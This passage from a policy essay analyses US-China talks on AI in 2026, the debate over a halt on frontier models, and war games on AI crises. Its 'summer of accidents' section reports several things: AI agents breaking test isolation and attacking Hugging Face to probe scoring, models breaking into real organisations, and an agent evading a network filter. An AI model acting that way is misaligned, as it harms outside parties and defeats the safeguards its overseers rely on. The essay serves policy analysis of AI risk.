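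Bessent's wording is also loose. He first referred to "any" military decision and then to "major" actions. In the same interview he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. Under that last version, an officer could order an attack and leave a swarm of drones to choose every target, so it would put few limits on Hegseth's new Autonomous Warfare Command.

"Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024. Kitsch Liao, who studies China at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that unless governments specify which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A tired officer who approves 50 recommended strikes in an hour would still count as "involved" in each one. The 2024 statement covers far fewer decisions, but its requirement is clearer.

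Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in the armed forces' use of AI, but Congress has passed neither, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen, and the three issued a "peace declaration". Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) highlights four subjects in it, none of which is AI: reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and the danger of nuclear war. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

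In the days after the summit, neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have announced anything firmer or a separate November session of the AI dialogue. Trump expects to see Xi again in December, when he hosts the G20 group of large economies in Florida.

### A summer of accidents

Several accidents in 2026 gave supporters of a slowdown concrete examples to cite. In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the online library of models. METR thought the attack was mostly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during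 badly configured tests.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that a leading company can lose control of its systems without realising it, although nothing in METR's account suggests a bid for power. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until the 20th that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a bank in Shanghai, the White House would have had nothing to report through its new channel for a week, and Beijing might well have suspected an American cyberattack. The channel would work much better if companies had to tell their governments quickly about unexplained behaviour.

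OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks in August. On 20 September another agent got round a network filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, testing and most other use of its most capable models with tools, and later that month it shelved the public release of a new one. This is the closest anyone has come to a halt, but it involves only one company, which imposed it on itself and will decide when to lift it.

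The accidents also changed what people in the industry were willing to say. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for preparations to slow down if necessary. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on how fast they move, and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

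Amodei committed Anthropic to only the first of his steps, letting evaluators in, and Altman promised to match it. This may well make a company more careful, but it does not by itself slow anyone down. Amodei would probably reply that a company that slows down alone falls behind. Governments make the same argument about each other. An agreement among competitors to develop products more slowly could also break American antitrust law unless the government allowed it.

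The White House responded with a voluntary accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord does not restrict what they may train, and no court can enforce it.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants something much stronger. On 23 September, the day Xi's state visit began, he introduced his bill to stop the largest training runs and called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause and a prohibition on superintelligence.

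Neither looks likely to succeed soon. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders would have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers by then, but most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants a pause and a ban, wrote in November that action "can't wait until 2027".

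She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who had helped devise the plan to deter superintelligence projects by threatening to sabotage them. VOA reports that Wang now finds it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. He wants researchers to leave the "default path", but he does not call for a halt in the passages VOA quotes.

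### Washington's reasons

The Trump administration's main argument against slowing down is that the United States leads and must keep its lead. According to Frudd, Trump announced at a press conference on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but added that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent told CNBC that competition and military safeguards are "two very different" subjects, so an understanding on one need not affect the other.

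Bessent also presents the lead as a defence. He said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, and that American companies at the frontier are the best protection against them. The first claim is wrong, because American agents attacked Hugging Face and American models broke into three organisations during Anthropic's tests. The second is more reasonable. If Chinese models kept getting better at finding flaws in software, American banks and power companies would want models at least as good to find those flaws first. But Chinese models would also stop improving under a mutual halt, which Bessent did not discuss. His argument is therefore a reason for the United States not to stop alone.

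Trump's second reason is money. He told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A halt on new frontier models would cost investors a great deal, because much of what they paid for is the expectation of better models. Whether the country would lose as much depends on how dangerous those models turn out to be, and Trump describes AI as "almost completely good".

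The administration also objects to international authority in principle. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports. Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. This objection is a bigger obstacle to a verified halt than the argument about the American lead, because it would remain even if China caught up. Allowing foreign inspectors into American data centres with the power to order chips switched off would be close to what Kratsios rejects. The United States has accepted foreign inspectors at missile bases and chemical plants before, but under presidents who thought the agreements were worthwhile.

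Bessent said in May that he doubted the United States and China would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected to build "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". In other words, he sees the lead as bargaining power, which is a fair reason to negotiate now, while the United States has it. It is harder to see why Beijing would accept rules it believed Washington had written to suit itself.

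### Beijing's reasons

Beijing has said less about why it would refuse to slow down, perhaps because the White House has not asked it to. Chinese officials usually call for both developing AI and governing it, which does not commit them to stopping. When the Foreign Ministry announced the talks in May, its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two countries should "promote the development and improve the governance of AI".

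China raised a more specific objection in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It called for AI to remain under human control, but opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI and technological monopolies that disrupt the supply of components. American export controls are the obvious target. China could easily see a halt that froze the American lead as another attempt to obstruct its development of AI.

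China's position on nuclear weapons supports the same conclusion. Trump has wanted a nuclear arms-reduction treaty with China and Russia since his first term. According to The Korea Times, China has consistently refused, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. If Chinese officials reasoned about AI in the same way, they would reject a halt that kept them behind. They might accept a halt more readily if it capped both countries' computing power at the same level, but American officials would find that much harder to accept.

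In public, though, Xi sounds readier than Trump to accept rules. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called again for human control in Shenzhen, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Xi may mean it, and China's powerful ruling party has its own reasons to fear technology that nobody controls. But China is in second place, so it also has the most to gain from rules that slow the leader, and endorsing "human control" commits Xi to nothing until somebody defines the term.

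To reach an agreement, Trump would have to reverse a principle he has stated many times, while Xi would only have to accept specific limits and inspections that he has never publicly discussed. Xi's acceptance might prove just as hard to obtain, and no one will know until an American president proposes such terms.

### Has either side moved?

Trump's rhetoric on AI regulation shifted considerably in two months. In mid-September he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. By 19 November he was telling Fox News, "We both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes," and promising to work on them with Xi. But he also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen summit.

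He has not described the regulations, which could include shared tests or consist only of the incident channel. That same week, his administration was tightening restrictions on Chinese computing power with the rule on remote access to chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that rule. Bessent's department is therefore leading the AI talks with China while helping to restrict China's access to chips.

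The two policies can coexist, as they did when Washington negotiated with Moscow over nuclear weapons while refusing to sell it computers. But the chip restrictions may leave Washington with less to offer later. Bessent says Chinese companies are placing few orders for Nvidia's H200 because they are trying to build their own supply, though he thinks they are many years behind. If they succeed, a promise to relax the controls will give Washington little leverage, and inspectors will find chips harder to track because they will no longer all come from a few friendly companies.

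If the talks become more serious, the first signs will probably be mundane, such as officials publishing a definition of an incident, naming the offices that send and receive warnings, or testing a model together. Any of these would show that the two bureaucracies can do technical work on AI, which they would have to do on a much larger scale to verify a halt.

### Rehearsing the decision

Leaders' public statements may be a poor guide to what they would do in an emergency. RAND explores this in its "Day After AGI" exercises, where players act as the president's senior national-security advisers. In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, a major cyberattack hits the United States, and players must recommend a response without knowing whether a hostile state, some other group or an AI system outside human control is behind it.

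The July attack makes this scenario seem less far-fetched. It also shows why an incident channel could matter. The president's usual options for responding to a Chinese attack are threats and retaliation. But if an uncontrolled AI is responsible, he may need China's help to shut down computers on Chinese territory, and a retaliatory strike would be disastrous because it would make China much less likely to help.

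The exercise is much less informative about a halt. Its players manage a crisis rather than decide, months or years earlier, whether to stop building more capable systems. They also represent only the American government, so even if every group proposed a mutual halt, that would not show whether China would agree to one or comply with it.

In any role-play, players lose nothing if they choose badly, and they are seldom the people who would make the real decision. The designers also influence the result through the information and options they provide. If a briefing lists sanctions, cyberattacks and air strikes, few players will think of a treaty.

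Small numbers are another problem. Suppose ten similar groups play and none of them proposes a halt. If each group actually had a 26 per cent chance of doing so, ten refusals in a row would still happen about 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05

So the ten sessions could not rule out that roughly one group in four would want a halt.

War games are better at revealing how people reason than at predicting what they will do. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied American games from the Cold War and found that players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, which suggests a restraint not reflected in official doctrine. An accurate game can also fail to change policy. In 1964 senior American officials took part in the SIGMA games on Vietnam, in which bombing the North failed to stop the war and drew the United States in further. The United States began its bombing campaign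 the following year.

An exercise about a halt would need two teams, one for each country, that include experienced former officials. It would also need a specific offer that includes inspections. The organisers could vary the evidence of cheating and the estimated risk of losing control to see which changes the players' minds.
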